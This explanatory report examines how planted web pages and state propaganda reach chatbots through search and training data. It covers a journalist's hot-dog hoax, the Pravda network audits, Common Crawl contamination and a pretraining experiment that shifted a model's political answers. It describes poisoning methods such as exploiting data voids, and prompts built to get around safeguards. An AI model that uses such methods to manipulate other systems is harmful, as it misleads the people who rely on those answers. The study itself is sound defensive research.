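In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested how easily he could change a chatbot's answer. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had received a tip about people all over the internet influencing chatbots with articles on their own websites. He wrote "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal site, which gets little traffic. The article said that competitive hot-dog eating was very popular among technology journalists and ranked him first.

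Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) describes a false article that took 20 minutes to write and presented its writer as a champion hot dog eater. As evidence, the article cited the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which never took place. It listed invented competitors alongside real journalists who had agreed to appear. Within a day, Gemini, ChatGPT and the AI Overviews above Google's search results were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

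This is a clearer example of retrieval than bixonimania, because training could not have taken effect within a day. But it is one journalist's test of one claim, and it does not show how often the chatbots repeated the claim, or whether Claude recognised the article as unreliable or failed to find it.

Germain's page was also the only one that ranked the best hot-dog eaters in technology journalism. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data on searches for the subject was a flat line, meaning hardly anyone had ever looked for it. In this data void, a careful person with the same search results might have doubted the championship but would have found nothing that contradicted it.

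### Google's reply

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the definition of spam at the top of its spam policies. In a copy from March 2025, Google had defined it as web content "designed to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems in order to rank highly". The new definition covers techniques as well as content, and one of its examples is "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the policies may fall in the rankings or disappear from the results.

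Google presented this as a clarification. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) quotes the company's log of changes, which says the purpose was to make clear that the policies cover all of Google Search. Ticong (2026), in *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, connects the change with the BBC's findings and reports that Google says it was already enforcing these rules. If so, the rules in force in February did not stop Germain's article.

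Most of the specific abuses listed in Google's policies involve quantity or concealment, such as stuffing a page with keywords, hiding text from human readers and generating many pages of little value. The policies also list buying an expired domain to exploit its old reputation, which resembles the first step in split-view poisoning. A single readable article on its author's own site looks like none of these. The general definition would cover it, since the author meant to manipulate an AI response, but Google would first have to recognise the claim as false or work out what the author intended. Quality filters for training data have the same difficulty.

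According to the same policies, Google generally presumes a new page to be as good as the rest of its site. This is reasonable for most pages, but it would also help a hoax on a respectable preprint server. The definition mentions only responses in Google Search, so it doesn't obviously extend to the separate Gemini app, and it cannot bind OpenAI or Microsoft.

### Questions with better competition

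The bixonimania experiment allows a rare comparison of how the same false pages affected chatbots' answers when other relevant sources were scarce and when they were plentiful. When users asked about the disease by name, the hoax pages were the only sources available, and the chatbots described the disease as real. When Osmanovic Thunström gave only the symptoms, the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies first. It mentioned bixonimania only after she had rejected those, mentioned long hours in front of a screen and said she was thinking of buying blue-light glasses, and even then it offered several other conditions first.

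Doctors have written a great deal about red eyelids, which kept the invented disease near the bottom of the list. She did not publish counts for the two kinds of question, so the comparison is informal, but it is consistent with the condition that false passages must outnumber correct ones. If a search returns five passages that all answer a question, at least three must be false to meet it, which is hard to arrange on a well-covered subject.

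The hot-dog test is therefore weak evidence of whether one article could change a chatbot's answer about the capital of France or the safety of a common vaccine. PoisonedRAG changed answers to well-documented questions, but only after its texts had pushed nearly all the accurate passages out of the top five search results. A false story of Donald Trump's death, which appeared as part of a protest against AI companies, was about a subject with far more coverage than the one in the hot-dog test.

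Subjects with little online coverage can still be important. People ask chatbots about rare diseases, small companies and local officials, and a search may find only a handful of pages. The tip that led to Germain's article concerned people who were already exploiting this for their own benefit. Political claims usually attract more coverage, and accurate reports compete with propaganda for a place in the results. Auditors have tested chatbots on such claims from Russian sources.

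## The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect, 2022 to 2026

The best known of those Russian sources is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that automatically republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Few people read them. Since early 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether the operators are publishing mainly for machines and how much the network has changed chatbots' answers. The suspected tactic, called LLM grooming, is to publish text in bulk to shape the output of language models.

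### What the network publishes

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, published the first detailed account of the network, *Portal Kombat*, in 2024. It found three groups of sites, 193 in all, with related servers and page designs.

| Group | Sites | Created | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news portals | 147 | 2013 to 2023 | People in Russia and Ukraine |
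| Sites with addresses ending in "-news.ru" | 41 | April to December 2022 | Russian speakers in Ukraine |
| Sites with "pravda" in the address | 5 | 2023 | People in Western countries that support Ukraine |

The local portals aimed at Russia mostly carried news about sport, festivals and official events. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the operators added sites for individual Ukrainian towns, and a year later they turned to Western countries. VIGINUM attributed the network to TigerWeb, a web development company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network*. In *The Pravda network*, the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced the network to the same company through its own website forensics.

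The sites publish only copied material, which software takes from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites and then translates. The translations can be clumsy. One French article called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column". In less than three months of 2023, the five "pravda" sites published 152,464 articles, or about 1,700 a day. Pravda articles mention the state news agency TASS more often than any other source, with 136,000 mentions in the database behind DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*.

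Most Pravda pages are therefore copies of propaganda that somebody else wrote. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) gives an example. A Russian operation that impersonates trusted sources claimed that Human Rights Watch had counted 450 Ukrainians dying every month as they crossed the Tisza river to avoid the draft. Men have drowned in the river, but in June 2024 the Russian state outlet RT had reported 45 deaths in total, which was accurate at the time. Eleven Pravda sites repeated the false figure, so someone searching for it would find what looked like several separate reports. Newspapers that reprinted the KGB's AIDS story had the same effect.

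### How large it is, and who reads it

The usual estimate of the network's output is 3.6 million articles a year. It comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The project, a US nonprofit, counted 97 distinct sites in the Pravda part of the network, chose ten at random and recorded how many articles each published in 48 hours. It then multiplied the average by the number of sites:

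213.4 articles per site × 97 sites ≈ 20,700 articles in 48 hours

The project reports 20,273 articles per 48 hours, which is the result for 95 sites, but both figures come to more than 3.6 million a year. The estimate is rough because the Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample. It is probably also too low, because the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

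The sample dates from January and February 2025, though others have since quoted 3.6 million as the number of articles published in 2024. Marchl and her co-authors give 6.3 million articles for 2025, from nearly 300 active sites.

Very few people seem to visit the Pravda network's sites. VIGINUM reported that the five "pravda" sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. The American Sunlight Project found that the network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers each. The figure of 955 monthly visitors for pravda-en.com probably understates the English-language audience, because the operators had by then redirected that address to a newer one.

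### Are machines the intended readers?

The American Sunlight Project inferred from this contrast between output and audience that the network was aimed at web crawlers. The sites have no search function, their formatting is poor and scrolling often fails. The operators would presumably have fixed these problems if they wanted human readers. Crawlers don't need a search box, and they collect the text whether or not anyone reads it.

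The project presented LLM grooming as one of three possible motives. The other two were to spread pro-Russian material as widely as possible and to exploit the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim more readily after encountering it several times. *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* (2025) mentions a fourth possibility, that the network exists to impress Western observers with Russia's reach.

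The network's history weakens the inference. Its operators were running similar automated portals years before chatbots became popular, so they did not invent the format for language models, though they may have expanded it for that purpose. The formatting may also be bad simply because that takes less work. A contractor who wanted to show a client large numbers would publish in much the same way for any audience.

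NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, added evidence about intent. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces Russian propaganda, said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Pravda sites have spread Dougan's stories, but NewsGuard gives no indication that he runs them.

The clearest documents come from a different organisation, the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under American, British and EU sanctions. Bloomberg obtained 73 of its leaked documents in 2026, and Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises them. One proposal was to create about 200,000 web pages for Germany and edit at least 100 items a month, to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. The agency also proposed an imitation of Wikipedia for Armenia, less than two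 months before an election there. These are plans by a company selling its services, so they are weak evidence of results. But they show that at least one Russian contractor was considering LLM grooming, which makes it more believable that TigerWeb had the same motive.

Descriptions of the Pravda network's purpose have become more confident. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project wrote that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood language models. NewsGuard declared the purpose "confirmed" the next month, and DFRLab called it almost certain in 2026. None of them produced a plan or a statement from TigerWeb. The inference is reasonable, but it still rests mainly on the sites' design, their volume and their lack of readers.

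### NewsGuard's audit of March 2025

Whatever the operators want, their pages may affect chatbots. NewsGuard tested this and published the results on 6 March 2025, in NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Its analysts chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Grok. They used three prompts for every claim:

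- An "innocent" prompt asked neutrally whether the claim was true.
- A "leading" prompt assumed that it was true and asked for details.
- A "malign" prompt asked the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get around its safeguards.

In their 450 answers, the chatbots repeated the false claim 33.55% of the time, refuted it 48.22% of the time and gave no useful response 18.22% of the time. When the analysts asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Zelensky had not banned it, and the company had never offered the app in Ukraine.

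The audit is good evidence that chatbots were retrieving Pravda pages. Eight of the ten showed their sources, and seven of those eight cited the network. In 56 answers, the chatbots linked to Pravda stories that contained the false claims. One claim, about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump, dated from February 2025, so the chatbots could hardly have learned it in training before the audit.

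NewsGuard's audit is much weaker evidence that the network caused a third of the answers to be false. The percentages imply 151 false answers. Only 56 answers of any kind contained a Pravda link, so at least 95 of the false ones did not. Some of these came from the two chatbots that don't show sources, which may have used Pravda pages without linking to them. But a chatbot could also have found the same story on RT, Telegram or another source the network had copied. To isolate the network's contribution, NewsGuard would have needed to compare answers with and without Pravda pages in the search results.

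NewsGuard claims in its opening paragraph that 3.6 million propaganda articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". This goes well beyond its audit, in which the chatbots cited 92 of them.

### The data-void reply

In October 2025 the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review published a study with a very different result, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On 22 April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) entered 13 English prompts into ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in Manchester and in Bern. Because chatbots can give a different answer each time, they ran four instances of each chatbot in each city and collected 416 answers.

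Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site for any reason. The citations depended heavily on the kind of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Number of prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Prompts adapted from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims that matched Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

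Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because of data voids. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared in response to all kinds of prompts. The links appeared only when the question closely matched a Pravda story and other outlets had written little or nothing on the subject.

Even then, the chatbots usually did not endorse the story. Four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation, but about a third presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports. Only one explicitly warned that the Pravda site itself was a source of disinformation.

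The pattern of citations is convincing evidence that competition matters, and it fits what happened with the bixonimania hoax. But data voids do not explain most of the false answers. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21 false answers, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. At least 17 of the false answers did not use a Pravda link as support. Gemini may have relied on pages it did not list, relied on something it had learned, or just agreed with the question. The researchers think hallucination is unlikely to be the main cause, because several chatbots supported the same claims, but they did not test for it.

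A deliberate campaign can also benefit from a data void, as Golebiewski and boyd had described. VIGINUM saw this happen with the Pravda sites in October 2023. The French site did not appear among the first Google results for "France Ukraine", but it came top for the much rarer query "leader palestine syndicate".

Alyukov and colleagues considered this possibility. They argue that operators aiming at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it. This is a fair point about intent, but it matters less for the effect, because anyone who publishes millions of articles on all kinds of subjects will fill some voids without looking for them.

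### Why one audit finds 5% and another 70%

NewsGuard scored an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the false claim, even with a caveat urging caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of confusing repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules partly address this criticism, because they counted an answer as a refutation if it called the claim misinformation, though not if it repeated the claim hesitantly.

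They also object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts and that it used obscure ones designed to evade safeguards. The second objection applies to some of the malign prompts, which were a third of the total. NewsGuard defends such prompts by arguing that propagandists use chatbots to write new versions of false stories. Lawfare describes NewsGuard's other personas as realistic users, such as a voter looking for information.

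NewsGuard's later test of Claude allows a partial check, because Marchl and colleagues separated the two kinds of user. On pro-Kremlin claims from early 2026, Claude repeated the falsehood in 3 of 20 answers to innocent and leading prompts and in 2 of 10 answers to malign ones. Leaving out the malign prompts would have lowered the overall rate only from 17% to 15%, but with just 20 answers remaining, one different answer would change that rate by five points.

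Easier prompts account for only part of the difference between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues collected 160 answers to prompts adapted from NewsGuard's report. Even if all 21 of the false answers they found had come from those prompts, the rate for those prompts would have been 13%. The stricter scoring and the smaller selection of chatbots probably explain much of the remaining gap. Timing may also have lowered the rate, because NewsGuard had published its audit nearly seven weeks earlier and a search for the same claims could have returned its corrections.

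GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) shows how high the rate can be when researchers deliberately ask about claims with little coverage. GDI, which studies disinformation, commissioned a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had barely mentioned. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and about 70% of these answers repeated the claim.

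An answer counted as "repeated" even if it named the Russian source and expressed doubt. One of Claude's answers, for example, included the Russian defence ministry's claim to have captured the village of Volnoye, but added that Claude could find no independent confirmation. One of Mistral's answers presented the capture as fact, with no caveat. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. These made up about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's.

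The think tank Demos found a rate between these extremes. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian front organisation. About one answer in six supported the claims, and 52% refuted them.

| Test | Claims | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Spread by the Pravda network | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33% |
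| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Kremlin claims, broad and specific | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026, Claude only | Pro-Kremlin claims, typical prompts | Repeating the claim | 15% |
| Demos, 2026 | From one Russian front organisation | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
| GDI, 2026 | Chosen from data voids | Repeating the claim, even with attribution or doubt | About 70% |
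| The same GDI test | Chosen from data voids | Presenting the claim as true | 20% and 34% |

NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots with false claims about general news. Mezha, a Ukrainian news site, reports that the average rate at which chatbots repeated the claims rose from 18% to 35% in a year. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi attributed the rise to chatbots no longer declining questions and starting to search the web. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated ten false claims more than 28% of the time. That round did not repeat the Pravda audit, so the difference between the audit's 33% and this 28% cannot show whether the network's influence has declined.

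Asking a chatbot a question only once can also mislead, because its answer may vary. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini's verdict on a claim differed between instances 17% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times and got answers ranging from flat confirmation to saying there was no evidence.

### What ordinary users are likely to see

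These rates don't measure how often people encounter Russian propaganda in a chatbot, because the researchers built their questions around false claims. A researcher writing for UTS (2025), an Australian university, instead asked ChatGPT and Copilot about Russia's motives in the conflict with Ukraine, and both gave mainstream explanations. The German broadcaster NDR found the network cited in answers to only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

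Some real users reach the network through chatbots. 24 Kanal's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* describes web-traffic data for the last three months of 2025, in which Claude accounted for almost 10% of the visits to News Pravda from links on other sites. That may still be very few visits if the total was small. The visitors could also have been following a link in an answer that debunked a story from the network, or checking the chatbot's sources for an audit.

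Links from other sites may make the network's pages easier for chatbots to find, because search engines treat links as a sign of importance. ISD's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro Russia Pravda network* counted roughly 900 sites, including major news outlets, that had linked to Pravda articles over a year. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia's references and in the notes X users add to misleading posts. Marc Faddoul, who runs the nonprofit AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that even articles exposing the network might raise its search ranking.

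It is well established that chatbots have retrieved and cited Pravda pages through search, and that some have repeated false claims based on them. This happens mostly with narrow questions that few other sources answer. Measuring how often it affects the public would require a sample of real conversations, which the companies hold.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined the other route, training, by searching Common Crawl for Pravda pages. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

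The site is easy to crawl because it publishes a file specifying which pages crawlers may visit and a sitemap listing its articles. Many ordinary publishers do the same to attract search engines, so we can't tell from these files which crawlers the operators wanted to attract. DFRLab suggests that Common Crawl's software had begun to treat the site as more valuable.

Developers whose crawls ended before this growth had little of the material to filter. The crawls behind *Olmo 3*, for example, stopped only weeks after the count of 37. The training data for the later *JoyAI-LLM Flash* could have included far more of it, though nobody has reported whether any passed the filters.

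A single monthly release of Common Crawl contains about two billion pages, so the forty thousand Pravda articles would make up only 0.002% of it even if they all appeared in one release. DFRLab nevertheless predicts that they will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but offers no experiment to support this. The prediction is more plausible for obscure subjects, where the network might supply a large share of the available pages, but DFRLab did not measure the network's share of the pages on any subject.

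Removing duplicates would also reduce the amount of this text in a model's training data, because many of the articles are copies of stories on other sites. A developer's software would probably keep translations, though, because their wording is new. DFRLab expects the network's effect to be clearest in languages other than English, where there is less other text to train on.

### What Llama could recite

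DFRLab tested whether propaganda in the archive had entered a model's training data, using Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta that has had no instruction tuning. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage almost word for word, that passage was very probably in its training data, usually more than once.

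The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles and almost a year before Common Crawl contained even 37 of its English articles, so the test could not show whether models learn from Pravda. DFRLab tested other propaganda instead.

| Source | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Completed almost word for word |
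| Reliable Russian News (RRN), a site in Russia's Doppelgänger influence campaign | Nearly 10,000 archived pages | No text reproduced |
| News sites in Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese public relations firms | Pages archived without their article text | No text reproduced |
| A press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, distributed through Glassbridge sites | Archived with its text | Completed almost word for word |

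Common Crawl's crawler saved empty pages from the Glassbridge news sites because it does not run JavaScript, which the sites need to display their articles. The paid press releases on the same network were ordinary text and did not need JavaScript.

Although RRN's pages were readable, Llama could not complete them. DFRLab takes this as a sign that being in Common Crawl is not enough for a page to end up in a model's training data. Meta's filters may well have removed RRN's pages. But a model memorises only some of its training text word for word, so Llama may have been trained on RRN articles without being able to reproduce them.

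A successful completion doesn't show how the article got into the training data either. News sites and press-release services often carry the same text, and Meta may have used copies that did not come from Common Crawl. The completion also doesn't show that the model would state the article's claims as fact. DFRLab supplied the first sentence of a propaganda piece, and a model trained to predict text should continue it in the same vein. The researchers did not ask Llama whether the laboratories existed, or compare its answers with those of a model that had not been trained on the article.

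At least one major model was trained on text from Russian and Chinese state media, but DFRLab's broadest claim, that "LLM training data has already been compromised", is unsupported for the Pravda network. "Compromised" also implies a change in the model's answers that nobody measured. DFRLab cites the 250-document experiment as well, which did not test belief in a false claim. Tian and Rizoiu corrected their models' direct answers with further training, though this sometimes weakened other abilities, so DFRLab's warning that only full retraining can repair a model is also too strong.

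The Pravda network's presence in crawls is well documented, but its effect on what models learn is unknown. A proper test would need a large base model trained on crawls from 2025 or later, with search turned off. Researchers could ask it about false claims that appeared only on Pravda sites and about similar claims that nobody had published. This might be hard to arrange because the network copies nearly everything it publishes, so a model could have learned the same story from TASS or RT.

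## State media in training data, 2013 to 2026

TASS and RT, two of the sources that the Pravda network copies, are state media: news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They write for human readers and were publishing in bulk long before chatbots were widely used. Many of their articles contain no invented facts but are slanted by which facts the editors choose and the words they use to describe them.

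In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted factual statements from Russian and Ukrainian state media about Crimea, which Russia seized from Ukraine in 2014. Russian outlets wrote that the peninsula "rejoined Russia" and that 96.77% of its voters had chosen to. A Ukrainian outlet wrote that the vote took place under pressure from the Russian military. The percentage was the official result, so a fact-checker would confirm it without learning that Russian soldiers were present.

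### Chinese state text in an open corpus

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues reported six studies of how government control of the press affects chatbots. They focused on China because its Publicity Department scripts some news articles, and researchers can trace the official wording as newspapers, apps and ordinary websites repeat it.

AI companies don't disclose their training corpora, so the team searched CulturaX, a public web-crawl corpus with 189.5 million documents in Chinese. They compared each document with scripted news articles and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's companion website, a program split every document into runs of five words and scored their similarity to those in each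 official article, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (the same runs in the same proportions). A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Of the documents that mentioned the party's plenums (its periodic leadership meetings), 24% matched. The researchers note that 1.64% is 41 times the share that came from the Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison somewhat understates Wikipedia's share, because it counts copies of official text on any website but counts Wikipedia articles only on Wikipedia's own site.

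The team then looked for signs of the same text in five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of Chinese state media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text. They gave the models the first half of each phrase. The models completed the state-media phrases 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed the others.

*Memorization Evidence* counted a completion if single-character changes amounting to less than 40% of its length would turn it into the real ending, which is a fairly loose standard. As in DFRLab's test of Llama, a completion also can't show where the developer got the text, but it is good evidence that the companies had not removed all such text.

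### Adding state media to a model's training

Only one of the six studies changed a model's training data, so it provides the only direct causal evidence. The researchers continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on one of three collections: scripted state news, other news from state-controlled outlets, or general Chinese web text. They then compared its answers about Chinese politics with those of a version without the extra pretraining.

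*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that after extra training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer in about 80% of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese (50% would mean no effect). The model described China as an autocratic country before the extra training, but afterwards denied this and called China a democracy. The effect was weaker in English. Among languages other than Chinese, it was strongest in those with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese.

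General Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so than scripted news, and the effect of unscripted state news was between the two. The effect specific to scripted news is therefore the difference between the results for scripted news and general web text, which is smaller than the difference between 50% and 80%.

In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers advise caution about this result because recently added documents affect a model more strongly. This also strengthened the effect of false text in the experiments on planted facts. The study shows that official news can change a model's answers, but not how much it would change them if it made up 1.64% of the Chinese text and were spread through a pretraining corpus.

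### Asking the same question in two languages

If commercial models had learned from this material, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* tested this with 828 prompts about leaders, countries and institutions, such as whether Mao Zedong was a good leader, each asked in both languages. Nine people compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each came from. They rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries. The model was therefore not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

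Language models also judged the answers. Fortune (2026) reports that they preferred the Chinese-language answer 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Opus judged Anthropic's, which is a weakness, though the human ratings of GPT-3.5 were similar. The gap also appeared with 822 political questions that users asked ChatGPT in Chinese.

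These audits are correlational, and Chinese and English text differ in more than the amount of state media. People who write in Chinese outside the official press may hold different views from people who write in English. A model may also have learned to adjust its answers to the country a user seems to come from.

The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Each model answered about 135 questions per country (*Cross-National Audit* gives the design), and the researchers compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. Claude 3 Sonnet's answers in the local language were more favourable than its English ones 75% of the time in countries rated "very serious" and 54% of the time in countries rated "good". This too is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom may also have less text online in their languages,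 and models may handle those languages less well. The researchers accept that none of their studies could prove the claim alone.

### The same tests on newer models

By the time *Nature* published the paper, the companies had essentially retired the models it tested. Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated the tests on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom was correlated with more pro-government answers (−0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation).

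Messing also reports that the newer models complete state-media phrases far more often. Changes to the test may explain some of this increase, because the newer models were instructed to continue the text without commentary and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. Comparing state-media phrases with ordinary phrases within the same model avoids this problem, and the models still completed the state-media phrases at least as often as the ordinary ones.

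A test that looks only for a gap between languages will miss a slant that is present in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, showed a smaller gap than the others, with its Chinese answers about China more pro-China than its English ones only 59% of the time. But when the researchers compared the models with one another, it was the most pro-China in both languages. According to *Model Audit*, its English answers were already strongly pro-China and described the political system with the official slogan "whole-process people's democracy".

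### Why the controlled share rose while state media shrank

Li and colleagues counted state media from many countries besides China. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. The articles come from the FineWeb and FineWeb2 corpora, so the dataset includes only text that remained after filtering. The researchers identified the articles by web address, using State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. Outlets such as RT and China's Xinhua count as controlled, while public broadcasters such as the BBC count as independent.

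Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media's share of all English pages fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. The page counts in the table, estimated from the published percentages, show how both changes could happen at once.

| | First crawl, 2013 | Last crawl, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All English pages | 215 million | 197 million |
| Pages from controlled state media | About 300,000 | About 350,000 |
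| Pages from independent state media | About 470,000 | About 21,000 |
| Controlled share of state-media pages | 39% | 93% |
| State media as a share of all pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |

Controlled pages increased by about a sixth, while independent pages fell by about 95%. The controlled share rose mainly because the independent outlets disappeared.

The controlled share rose in two jumps. The first took it from 36% to 60% between two consecutive crawls in 2016. Li and colleagues found that the number of controlled pages had more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. A change that abrupt probably reflects what the crawler collected more than what governments published. By early 2017 a single crawl contained roughly a million controlled pages, nearly three times as many as in 2025. The second jump took the share to about 80% by mid-2024 and above 90% by spring 2025, as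 independent pages fell to a fraction of their earlier number.

### Publishers that refuse crawlers

Li and colleagues attribute the later jump to publishers opting out of web crawling. Crawlers that respect these requests, including Common Crawl's, then skip those publishers' articles. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) says most major established news sites block AI companies' crawlers because the companies don't pay for access. Many also put their articles behind paywalls, while state media are usually free.

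Each publisher has a good reason to refuse, but their combined refusals increase state media's share of the corpus. Golebiewski and boyd described data voids that form when reputable writers stop using a search term, and here reputable outlets are withdrawing whole archives. FDD argues that chatbots with web search have a similar problem, because they favour pages that users can open and so often send people to state media.

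The size of this effect on commercial models is unknown. Li and colleagues inferred the cause from page counts in public corpora, and a company that pays for newspaper archives would have a different mix of news. The dataset also leaves out private newspapers, so the 93% figure is not the controlled outlets' share of all news in a corpus. The researchers acknowledge that this share would be more informative, but they did not calculate it.

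### Ratings from 2025 applied to 2013

An outlet's independence can change, but Li and colleagues gave every article its outlet's 2025 rating. This affects the United States most. Voice of America and Radio Free Asia belong to the US Agency for Global Media, which State Media Monitor reclassified from independent to controlled in 2025, so everything these broadcasters have published since 2013 counts as controlled. The United States therefore becomes the largest supplier of controlled English pages, with about 9.2 million to Russia's 8.3 million, though it would have had none under the 2024 ratings.

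With ratings from 2022, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82% instead of from 39% to 93%. The trend is still upward, but the exact share depends on how the database rates a few very large outlets. Matching each article to a rating from its own year would fix this, and the researchers plan to seek the older ratings.

### Languages with little text

State media are a tiny part of the English web, but they make up much more of the text in some smaller languages. They supplied 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in FineWeb2 and 17.8% of the Uyghur pages. FineWeb2 had only 166,000 Uyghur pages, so about 30,000 state-media articles were enough to reach that share. In both languages, controlled outlets supplied nearly 60% of the state-media pages, and unrated outlets supplied most of the rest.

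These figures don't show which government's view dominates. The Uyghur pages classed as state-controlled may include some from Radio Free Asia, which long had a Uyghur service critical of Beijing. A high share of state media isn't always a sign of propaganda either, since independent broadcasters supplied all the state-media pages in Māori and Scottish Gaelic.

For Chinese, Li and colleagues report a share of 0.2%, about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The corpora differ, but the gap is probably due mainly to method. Li and colleagues counted pages on state media's own sites, while Waight and colleagues counted similar wording on any site. Most of the official text in a Chinese corpus may therefore be on pages that a list of state-media addresses would miss.

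### Territorial disputes

Li and colleagues also tested state media in retrieval. They used 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, written in the claimants' languages and in English. Four models from 2024 answered them with passages from state media in the prompt. The researchers measured bias with this formula:

bias = (agreement in the controlling country's language − agreement in the other claimants' languages) ÷ agreement in the other claimants' languages

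Agreement is the share of answers that match Wikipedia. If a model agrees with Wikipedia 80% of the time in the controlling country's language and 40% of the time in the other languages, its bias is 100%.

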